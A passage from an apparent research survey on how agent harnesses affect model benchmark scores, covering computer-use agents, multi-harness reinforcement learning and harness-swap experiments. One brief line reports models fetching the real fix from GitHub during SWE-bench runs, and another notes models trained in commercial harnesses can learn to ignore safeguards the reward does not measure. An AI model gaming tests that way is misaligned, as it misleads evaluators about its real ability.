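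Other conventions can't be reconciled by arithmetic alone. As with coding tools, a new harness may lack some of the actions that the model learned to call by name. The model is also trained with a certain amount of history. UI-TARS-2 receives the last few steps in full and summaries of older ones, so it couldn't compare the screen before and after a click if a harness sent only the latest screenshot. A developer's tool version sets many of these conventions, and a new version can change several at once. A builder who keeps an old version for a new model may therefore be giving the model actions or a screen size it wasn't trained on.

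Agent S2's manager and worker avoid the coordinate problem because the locator turns written descriptions into positions. A builder can replace the general model without changing any coordinates, but the new model still has to write descriptions that the locator can use.

### Changing only one module

Agashe and colleagues tested this by keeping Agent S2's locators and changing the general model. With 50 steps, GPT-4o solved 26.6% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than 3.7 on office tasks, where it used the text and spreadsheet modules almost twice as often. The general model's score in an assembled agent depends partly on how well it uses the other modules.

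A larger difference appears in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. One team paired Jedi-7B, a small model that locates items on the screen, with two planners. With 100 steps, the agent solved 29.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 51.0% with OpenAI's o3. With 15 steps, it solved 26.8% and 42.4%, so the extra steps hardly helped GPT-4o but helped o3 more.

Agashe and colleagues also kept the planner and changed only the visual locator. Two specialist models with 7 billion parameters each did better in this role than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model overall. The evidence is thin because these tests used a sample of only 65 tasks. Adding the text and spreadsheet modules raised the pass rate on that sample from 33.8% to 38.5%, a difference of three tasks.

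The manager has fared worse. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed it from Agent S2 and let the worker plan as it went. With GPT-5, the pass rate rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, and the average time per task fell by half. They argue that recent models can keep a short plan in context, while a manager's subgoals go out of date as the screen changes. This fits the results for planning modules in coding agents. However, the researchers didn't repeat the test with an older model, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 had learned to do the manager's job or the manager had never helped much. Their new agent, Agent S3, has no manager but can write and run code, and it solved 62.6% of tasks.

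### The same model in different harnesses

The leaderboard also allows a rough comparison of one model in several harnesses. All of these runs had up to 100 steps.

| Model | Harness | Can run code | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Basic screen actions | No | 23.0% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B as locator | No | 51.0% |
| o3 | Agent S2.5 | No | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent S3 | Yes | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UiPath Screen Agent | No | 67.1% |
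| Claude Opus 4.5 | VLAA-GUI | Yes | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic screen actions | No | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pointer Agent | Yes | 81.5% |

o3 more than doubled its score when another model located on-screen elements for it, so its main weakness was probably finding where to click. Sonnet 4.6 could already operate a screen well, but it still gained 9.4 points in an assembled harness.

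Different teams built and submitted these agents, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Access to code may explain much of Sonnet's gain, since a short script can replace dozens of clicks. Code access helps single models too. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% when it could use only the screen and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools. But code can't fully explain the differences between harnesses, because Opus 4.5 did about as well in UiPath's harness without code as in Agent S3 with it.

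### How the two designs have compared over time

The next table shows the best single model and the best assembled agent at five dates, counting only agents that made one attempt per task. The first row is from the original OSWorld and the others are from OSWorld-Verified.

| Date | Single model | Assembled agent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's computer-using agent, 32.6% | Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 34.5% |
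| End of July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | GTA1 with GPT-5, 63.4% |
| End of April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

Assembled agents had a clear lead in the summer of 2025, when the best reasoning models were still poor at clicking. That lead had almost disappeared by October, and in April 2026 a single model, H Company's Holo3, was ahead. Holo3 specializes in computer use and has only 35 billion parameters, so doing well at it didn't require a very large model.

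The assembled design was leading again by August 2026, but this is weak evidence that dividing the work among modules helps. The 4.2-point gap comes from one run of each agent and is less than twice its standard error. From October 2025 on, the assembled agents in the table could also run code, while the single models worked only through the screen.

### Choosing the best of ten attempts

The clearest advantage of an assembled system comes from running the whole agent several times. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had Agent S3 attempt each task ten times on separate copies of the same machine. A model then described what each action changed on the screen, and a judge compared the ten descriptions and picked one attempt. With GPT-5, this raised the pass rate from 62.6% to 69.9%.

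The gain comes from tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. The test had 159 such tasks out of 361, and the judge picked a successful attempt for 78.4% of them. A random choice would have succeeded on about 62% of them, an estimate derived from the overall scores. Of the other tasks, Agent S3 solved roughly 128 every time and 74 never, so the judge made no difference there.

The judge has to compare the attempts with one another. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for the attempts and had a judge rate each one separately, the pass rate was 50.4%, barely above the average of 49.8% for a single attempt. Having the judge compare all ten attempts raised it to 60.2%.

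Using different models for the attempts helps further, because they fail on different tasks. With four attempts by GPT-5, at least one succeeded on 74.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about the same. Two attempts by each raised this coverage to 79.1%. With ten attempts split between these models, the system's pass rate reached 72.6%, just above the human score. Adding Gemini 3 and GPT-5 mini raised the coverage of four attempts to 80.5%, but the judge picked a successful attempt less often, and the pass rate fell from 71.6% to 68.4%.

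This method doesn't require a separate planner or locator, so a developer could also use it with a single trained model. However, one attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten would cost about $7.20 before any judging. The method also works only when the attempts can't affect each other. It wouldn't suit a task like sending an email, because ten attempts could send the same email ten times.

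### Longer tasks in late 2026

The best agents score near 90% on OSWorld-Verified, which leaves little room to compare them. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 longer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, according to the research group Epoch AI. An agent gets a partial score for the checkpoints it reaches, and a stricter measure counts only fully completed tasks.

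In late November 2026, the leaderboard site Steel.dev ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first by the partial score, with 77.9%, but Anthropic had changed some tasks and their grading for that run. Simular's newest agent, Sai, followed with 73.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) and Claude Opus 5 (70.6%). But Sai fully completed 28.3% of the tasks, compared with 31.4% for Opus 5 in a separate run by the data company Snorkel AI. Simular's assembled approach is therefore competitive on long tasks but not clearly better.

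The harness still affects the scores of single models. The benchmark's developers ran two Claude models with ordinary tool calls and with batched calls, which let the model request several actions at once. Batching raised Opus 4.8's partial score from 49.3% to 54.8% but left Opus 4.7's at about 49%. Google and Meta each used their own harness for their entries. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra to speed up computer use. It reports that the two together finish the web tasks in Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as before, but this figure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

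Most of the remaining failures differ from those of 2024. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents now seldom have trouble with basic screen control, but they lose track of the user's constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask, and skip checking their work. However, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals, still found misplaced clicks among the important causes of failure. A separate module for locating screen elements could prevent some of those clicks, but it wouldn't help a model keep track of the user's constraints.

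## Training across many harnesses to make a model portable

A model trained in one harness picks up conventions that can fail in another. One remedy is to vary the harness during training, so that no single set of conventions reliably earns the reward.

The file-editing example from the section on training shows why this could work. There, a model that writes patches with probability *p* had an expected reward of 0.5p − 0.1 in a harness that accepts only patches and 0.4 − 0.5p in one that accepts only string replacements. If the developer splits training evenly between the two, the expected reward becomes

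½(0.5p − 0.1) + ½(0.4 − 0.5p) = 0.15

whatever *p* is. A fixed habit no longer pays in either direction, while a model that uses the format described in the prompt earns 0.4. Training therefore pushes the model toward reading the prompt.

With only two harnesses, though, the model can also earn 0.4 by recognizing which one it is in and recalling the matching format. That habit would be useless in a third harness. Adding more harnesses makes the formats harder to memorize, but the objective doesn't prevent it, so the only way to tell the two habits apart is to test the model in a harness it wasn't trained in.

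Mixing harnesses also complicates GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. Suppose three of four attempts succeed in an easy harness and one of four succeeds in a difficult one. If the trainer pools all eight, the mean reward is 0.5 and every success counts for +0.5. If it averages each harness separately, a success counts for +0.25 in the easy harness and +0.75 in the difficult one. Pooling therefore credits an attempt partly for being assigned to the easier harness. To avoid this, Song and colleagues compare attempts only within the same pair of task and harness. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in OpenClaw and Claude Code at once, and it matched or slightly beat models trained in either one alone. Each update used the same total number of attempts as in single-harness training, so the mixed model had only about half as many attempts per update in each harness.

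### Choosing 18 harnesses out of 243

Bai and colleagues varied the harness more systematically. From their 243 harnesses (three versions of each of five parts), they looked for a small subset in which each version of one part appears equally often with each version of every other part. Otherwise the model might, for example, see opaque tool names only when the harness also requires a plan, and learn to treat the two as one thing.

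Two parts with three versions each have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of versions. If each pair appears λ times, the subset contains N = 9λ harnesses, which is always a multiple of 9. The Rao bound, a result from the statistics of experimental design, also sets a minimum size for M parts with L versions each:

N ≥ 1 + M(L − 1) = 1 + 5 × 2 = 11

Roughly speaking, scores from a balanced set let you estimate 11 numbers: an overall average, and two differences between versions for each of the five parts. Nine harnesses give only nine scores, which can't determine 11 numbers, so the set needs the next multiple of nine, which is 18. In the set that Bai and colleagues constructed, each version appears six times and each pair of versions twice.

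Each task then runs in two of the 18 harnesses. The trainer picks the first at random and pairs it with the one that differs in the fewest parts. For example, the base harness has the plain version of every part. Its closest match gives the tools new but related names, adds decoy tools, and requires a plan with regular progress checks, while the other three parts stay the same. The model attempts the task eight times in one harness and, at the next update, eight times in the other. Picking the first harness at random spreads training over the whole set, and pairing it with its closest match keeps the change within each task small.

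Bai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 300 updates, once in the base harness alone and once in the 18 harnesses. The table gives scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of general office and computing tasks.

| Tested in | Untrained | Trained in the base harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness | – | 59.82 | 59.63 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 34.80 | 48.12 | 58.60 |
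| Claude Code | 37.56 | 46.02 | 49.62 |

Training across varied harnesses barely lowered the model's performance in the base harness. It also shrank the gap between the base harness and the unseen combinations of parts from 11.7 points to 1.0. But those combinations were only partly new, since every version of every part had appeared in training. In Claude Code, which is entirely outside the set, varied training improved performance by 3.6 points over training in the base harness.

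The gain on unseen combinations of familiar parts was unusually large on ClawGym-Bench, at 10.5 points. On JobBench-Easy and PinchBench, the gains on unseen combinations were only 0.7 and 4.5 points, while those in Claude Code were 4.2 and 9.5. Averaged over all three benchmarks, training across harnesses helped about as much in Claude Code (5.8 points) as on unseen combinations (5.2). The gain also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards, the ClawGym-Bench gain on unseen combinations fell from 10.5 points to 4.1.

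A further test by Bai and colleagues weakens the case for variety. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in several harnesses and averaged its scores over the three benchmarks. In Claude Code, the model scored 28.57 after training in the plain base harness and 37.22 after training in all 18. But it scored 36.11 after training in a single, more elaborate harness with renamed tools, cluttered output, frequent summaries and compulsory planning. Most of the advantage in Claude Code might therefore come from avoiding an unrealistically simple harness during training. On the unseen combinations, training in all 18 harnesses had a clearer lead, scoring 40.86 against 35.79 for the best single harness.

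Judging by GPT-5.4's grades of their trajectories, the models improved most from multi-harness training at keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. They improved less at reading tool output.

### When more harnesses make things worse

Bai and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different numbers of harnesses, with the same training budget each time. These are its scores on ClawGym-Bench.

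| Training harnesses | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.33 | 38.96 |
| 3, covering every version once | 48.76 | 43.80 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.90 | 42.78 |
| 18, balanced | 52.78 | 45.37 |

Training on all 243 combinations gave lower scores than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test.

The fixed budget probably explains part of this. Training runs for 300 updates of 16 tasks each, which gives 4,800 task-harness pairs, or about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243. Each version of each part appears in a third of the pairs either way, so having fewer pairs per harness matters only if the model has to learn how particular versions work together.

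How tasks were matched to harnesses may also matter. Each of the 243 harnesses has a closest match that differs in only one part, while any two of the balanced 18 differ in at least two, so the larger set gave each task a less varied pair. Some variety within a task seems to help. Running each task in two similar harnesses gave a score of 52.78 on the unseen combinations, compared with 49.76 for running it twice in the same harness. Pairing the harnesses at random gave 50.46, and using four per task gave 49.56.

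Most of these differences are only a few points, and each score comes from testing one trained model three times. Training again could easily reorder the multi-harness settings. Going from one harness to three makes a much larger difference, about three quarters of the total gain on unseen combinations.

Wei, Tu and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *HarnessBandit*. They trained a model of only 2 billion parameters for 150 updates of eight tasks each and tested it in OpenClaw. The untrained model scored 0.330. Training in OpenClaw and Codex raised the score to 0.493, but training in six harnesses, including those two, left it at 0.331. With six harnesses, the model practiced on only about 200 tasks in each, which was apparently too few for a model that small.

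The solution is a scheduler that chooses one harness for each update. It favors harnesses in which attempts at the same task earn different rewards, as GRPO requires. It also favors those whose updates change the weights in much the same direction as recent updates from the other harnesses. With the same budget, the model reached 0.506 in OpenClaw.

In a harness that none of the models had trained in, both plain mixtures made the model less reliable. The number of tasks it solved in all three trials fell from 43 out of 161 to 32 and 35. With the best training method, the scheduled one, that number stayed at 43, while the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 58 to 67.

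### Learning to transfer or just covering more harnesses

Yu and colleagues compared training in one harness with training in three, with the same tasks and training recipe. ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of OpenClaw. The table gives pass rates on ClawEval.

| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
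| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Only the middle row tests whether training transfers to other harnesses. Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, so about a quarter to a third of the gain carried over. The model in the last row was trained in all three harnesses. Its much higher score in Codex shows that training in Codex helps there, but is little evidence of how the model would do in a fourth harness.

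The model did better in ZeroClaw after splitting its training time between ZeroClaw and two other harnesses, but only by 2.5 points. Yu and colleagues report identical scores for their main model, which also trained in a plain ReAct loop, so the last row may describe training in four harnesses rather than three.

Training can help a model cope with an awkward harness, but the harness can still limit its performance. Even after training in OpenClaw, the model solved less than half as many tasks there as in ZeroClaw. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept custom tools, so the model had to learn about the benchmark's tools from documentation files. OpenClaw also uses far longer prompts.

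If a developer knows which harnesses its customers use, training the model in all of them may be good enough. Transfer matters more for private harnesses and ones that don't exist yet.

### Results from much larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes multi-harness training for models with 310 billion and about a trillion parameters. Xiaomi trained with four small harnesses built from the same minimal loop, with interchangeable prompts, tools and context management. It used Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent only for testing, not for this training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, the average pass rate in these three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between them and the training harnesses narrowed.

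This is good evidence that skills learned in simple harnesses carry over to commercial ones at large scale. It is weaker evidence that the variety of harnesses is the cause, because the results follow one model through multi-harness training without comparing it to a model trained in a single harness. Some of the gain may come from the model getting better at coding.

Xiaomi chose not to train in commercial harnesses because they contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward doesn't measure, so the model can learn to ignore them. The parts of these harnesses also depend on one another, which makes it hard to vary one at a time. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the KwaiKAT team trains in both simple and commercial harnesses so that the model gets used to context that a harness has cut or rearranged.

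DeepSeek published the broadest comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It tested the same weights in eight harness configurations, three of them modes of its own harness. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network. The second column shows which configurations DeepSeek names when describing its reinforcement learning.

| Harness | Named in training | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
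|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (tool calls written as programs) | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The model works well in every harness tested. Its best score on DeepSWE is 1.13 times its worst, while that ratio is at least 2.1 for the small trained models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested. The harness still makes a practical difference. On Terminal-Bench, the model fails 15.9% of tasks in Codex, about 1.7 times the 9.4% it fails in DeepSeek's Minimal mode.

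DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities don't depend on a particular harness's conventions, and attributes this to the variety of its training data. Since most of the eight configurations had a role in training, the table mainly shows that one model can learn many harnesses. The two that DeepSeek doesn't name as part of training, mini-swe-agent and Codex, are near opposite ends of the table. DeepSeek also adapted the tool schemas for Codex, so the model didn't use the original interface. OpenCode has the lowest DeepSWE score even though it was part of training.

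A harness's simplicity seems to explain the scores better than the model's familiarity with it. The top two configurations on both benchmarks give the model a single shell tool and little else. Familiarity may also have contributed, because DeepSeek ran a long series of training steps in its Minimal mode.

DeepSeek also trained its model across several versions of Claude Code and tested it in four. Scores ranged only from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench, so routine updates barely affected this model. DeepSeek's method included training separate copies in different harnesses and merging their weights, much as ByteDance did with its computer-use specialists.

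### How foreign the test harnesses are

A developer who holds a popular harness such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw out of reinforcement learning may still have trained the model on recorded runs from it earlier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which uses a newly written harness, nano-agent, to ensure that none of the evaluated models had trained in it. But nano-agent is a simple coding loop that resembles many others, so a harness that is both private and unusual would be a stricter test of portability.

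A model trained on varied harness data can still improve more in some harnesses than in others. Nex-N1, whose training data mixed several formats, gained far more in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent. *Harness-S* (2026) introduces a method that uses related harnesses to teach a 4-billion-parameter model skills it should keep when run in its original harness. The method transferred better to Claude Code and OpenClaw than training on a fixed mixture of harnesses did, but the model still scored lower in both than in its original harness.

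### What a developer gives up and gains

Training a model to be portable seems to have little effect on its performance in its home harness. Bai and colleagues measured a loss of 0.19 points, Song and colleagues saw no clear loss, and Yu and colleagues saw a small gain. But these comparisons involve small models and short training runs. They don't show what happens when a developer has already pushed a frontier model close to its limit in one harness, where spending training time on other harnesses might lower performance more.

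Training across many harnesses is harder in practice because each harness needs its own software and run lengths vary widely between them. At Xiaomi, one harness produced runs less than half as long as the others on the same data, which made the system's forecasts of memory use inaccurate. But Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, so training once for many harnesses is much cheaper than repeating training on that scale for each one.

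A developer may also have to give up some fine-tuning of the product. Cursor's penalty for unfinished to-do items, for example, makes no sense in a harness without a to-do list. One compromise is to train broadly first and specialize afterward, as Poolside does.

The commercial value of portability depends on what the company sells. A developer that releases its weights, or sells access to the model alone, needs the model to work in whatever harness the customer already has. SERA, for example, led its rivals in OpenHands, but a customer who compared them only in Claude Code would not have seen that lead. A company that sells the model and harness together has less incentive to make the model portable, because a model that works best in its native harness gives customers a reason to buy both.

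Even that company benefits from some portability, since it can update its harness without retraining the model. DeepSeek, which releases its weights and also has its own harness, plans to pursue both goals. It has shown that its model works in eight configurations and now intends to develop the model and the harness together.

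## What happens when frontier models change harness

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model for a new harness, and they rarely know which harness its developer trained it in. But they can run the same model in two harnesses and compare the results. Several teams did this in 2026 with leading Claude and GPT models and with recent open ones. Pass rates mostly changed by a few points, with some clear exceptions, while costs often changed much more.

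### Working out what a swap should do

The split of a score into model, harness and interaction needs one more term, because an agent rarely gets the same score twice. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as

score(m, h, r) = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

Here μ is the overall average, α_m and β_h are the effects of the model and the harness, γ_mh is the interaction, and ε is the noise from rerunning the same pair. Apart from noise, moving a model from harness *h* to harness *h′* changes its score by

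(β_h′ − β_h) + (γ_mh′ − γ_mh)

The first bracketed term is the same for every model, so you could measure it once and apply it to all of them. You can predict the effect of a swap only if the second bracketed term is small.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, the plain terminal harness, and in Codex, the models' native harness.

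| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain (points) | Codex score predicted from the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 47.8% |

The average gain, 10.4 points, is our estimate of the first bracket. Adding it to each Terminus-2 score gives a prediction that is 6.2 points too high for the full model and 4.3 too low for the smallest. These errors combine the interaction with noise, and we can't separate them with only one score per model-harness pair. But if we treat the runs as independent samples, the difference between the largest and smallest gains is nearly three times its standard error, so some of the interaction is probably real. The two smaller models also swap ranks between harnesses, but they are only 0.9 and 1.4 points apart, so this could easily be chance.

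The Claude models did about as well or better in Terminus-2 than Anthropic had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, against Anthropic's 53.4%, and Opus 4.5 came within 0.2 points of Anthropic's figure. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points when both ran in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 was ahead by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures. Differences in setup may account for part of this change. CAIS hid each project's git history and blocked GitHub, and even in Codex its GPT-5.4 scores were 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's.

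Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. These shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses are in the sample. The same calculation on CAIS's table gives 30% for the model and 59% for the harness, because all three models come from one family and one of the two harnesses was built for that family.

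### Harness swaps compared with reruns

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing a model's harness affects its results more than rerunning it in the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and reran every model in at least one harness. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

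They split the benchmark into the 45 tasks that annotators had expected to take more than an hour and 445 others that could be scored. The table gives pass rates in percent on the 445, with two numbers where they ran a pair twice.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
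| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by an average of 0.2 points across these four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though mini-SWE-agent provides a single shell tool and Claude Code provides a long prompt and a full set of file tools. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses was the best for two of the seven models, with a tie on the seventh.

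A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, as did a typical harness swap. Changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also checked whether a harness reliably solves particular tasks that another harness fails. For the two Qwen models, they looked at hard tasks that only one of two harnesses solved in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on five of these tasks, and a different harness succeeded each time on seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

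A single run can easily mislead, as the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show. In its first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have been reported as a harness effect if that had been the only run. When both runs were combined, no difference between the harnesses was significant.

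This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary swap changes little, but SWE-bench Verified can hide differences between harnesses. Opus 5.5 solves nearly every task in the larger set, which leaves little room for one harness to outperform another, and the models may have memorized some of the fixes. The hard set leaves more room for a difference but has too few tasks to measure it reliably. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

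DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also tested on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### The pairings that stand out

OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest exception in the table. It scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, which is more than chance would explain. Liu and Han attribute the difference to a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its attempts ended there, and 33 of those failed.

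That explanation may account for only part of the gap. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode attempt had hit the cap and reran each one twice with the old cap and twice with a larger one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts with each cap. That is six or seven extra tasks per run, or about 1.5 points over the full set, and the increase isn't statistically significant.

The same harness, OpenCode, also did better with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of about 14 percentage points. The lead held up in a rerun, but it is the largest of 21 comparisons on those tasks, so it probably overstates the true difference. On the other 445 tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with this model.

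OpenCode did well with DeepSeek's model but not with Qwen, so testing it only with DeepSeek's model would have misled a builder who planned to switch to Qwen. Liu and Han found that OpenCode's advantage or disadvantage on the hard tasks varied across the seven models by more than chance would predict, though the evidence is moderate (p = 0.013 and 0.019 in comparisons with the two other harnesses, before correcting for multiple tests).

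Sometimes a harness scores low because of the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness and model scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A gap of 20 or 30 points between production harnesses is therefore reason to suspect that one of them is badly connected.

### Native harness against neutral harness

Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a clear advantage in its developer's harness, though co-training ought to give one. Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code in the table above, but the difference wasn't significant after correction, and on the 45 hard tasks Claude Code was level with mini-SWE-agent or slightly behind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

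Arjmandi (2026) tested this more directly in *Harness or Model?*, using tasks the models are unlikely to have seen. Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from private company codebases and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task twice in Anthropic's claude-agent-sdk and twice in deepagents, a neutral harness. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's Codex and in deepagents.

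| Model and tasks | Native | Neutral | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, company code | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, company code | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
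| GPT-5.5, contest problems | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |

Neither overall difference is distinguishable from zero. The intervals are wide, though, so a native advantage (or disadvantage) of several points remains quite possible. The near-zero average for Opus also hides two large effects in opposite directions. Weighted by the number of tasks, they nearly cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25

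With a different mix of tasks, the same experiment could have shown a clear win for either harness. Arjmandi had noted in the plan that effects might depend on task type, and shuffling the task labels rarely produces a contrast this large (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems. The sample also overrepresents tasks on which the two native pairs had disagreed in a trial run, which make up 30% of the sample but 9% of the original pool.

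The pass rates also make the neutral harness look better in one respect, because they count some unfinished attempts as successes. Each attempt had a limit of 20 minutes, after which the grader tested whatever code was there. Opus reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts in the neutral harness and in only one in its native harness. Eleven of those 32 attempts had already produced a working solution, so they passed.

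METR, a research organization that tests AI capabilities, also found no native advantage. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two harnesses with METR's own. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To gauge the uncertainty, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, almost an even split. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't conclusive.

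Triframe is neutral but not minimal. Before each action, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR had also already found signs that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct and that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct, so it was comparing each native harness with the stronger of its own two harnesses for that model. METR used the general GPT-5 model, not GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex.

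### Do stronger models lose less?

Ramp, an expense-management software company, ran many late-2026 models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the three models that lost most from the move and the three that lost least. The index in the second column is a general measure of model ability by the firm Artificial Analysis.

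| Model | Index | Native harness | Command line only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, micjm found that those with a higher index tended to lose less. A straight line explains about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304), and a trend this strong would turn up by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.051). The trend is plausible, since a stronger model should be better at working with unfamiliar tools.

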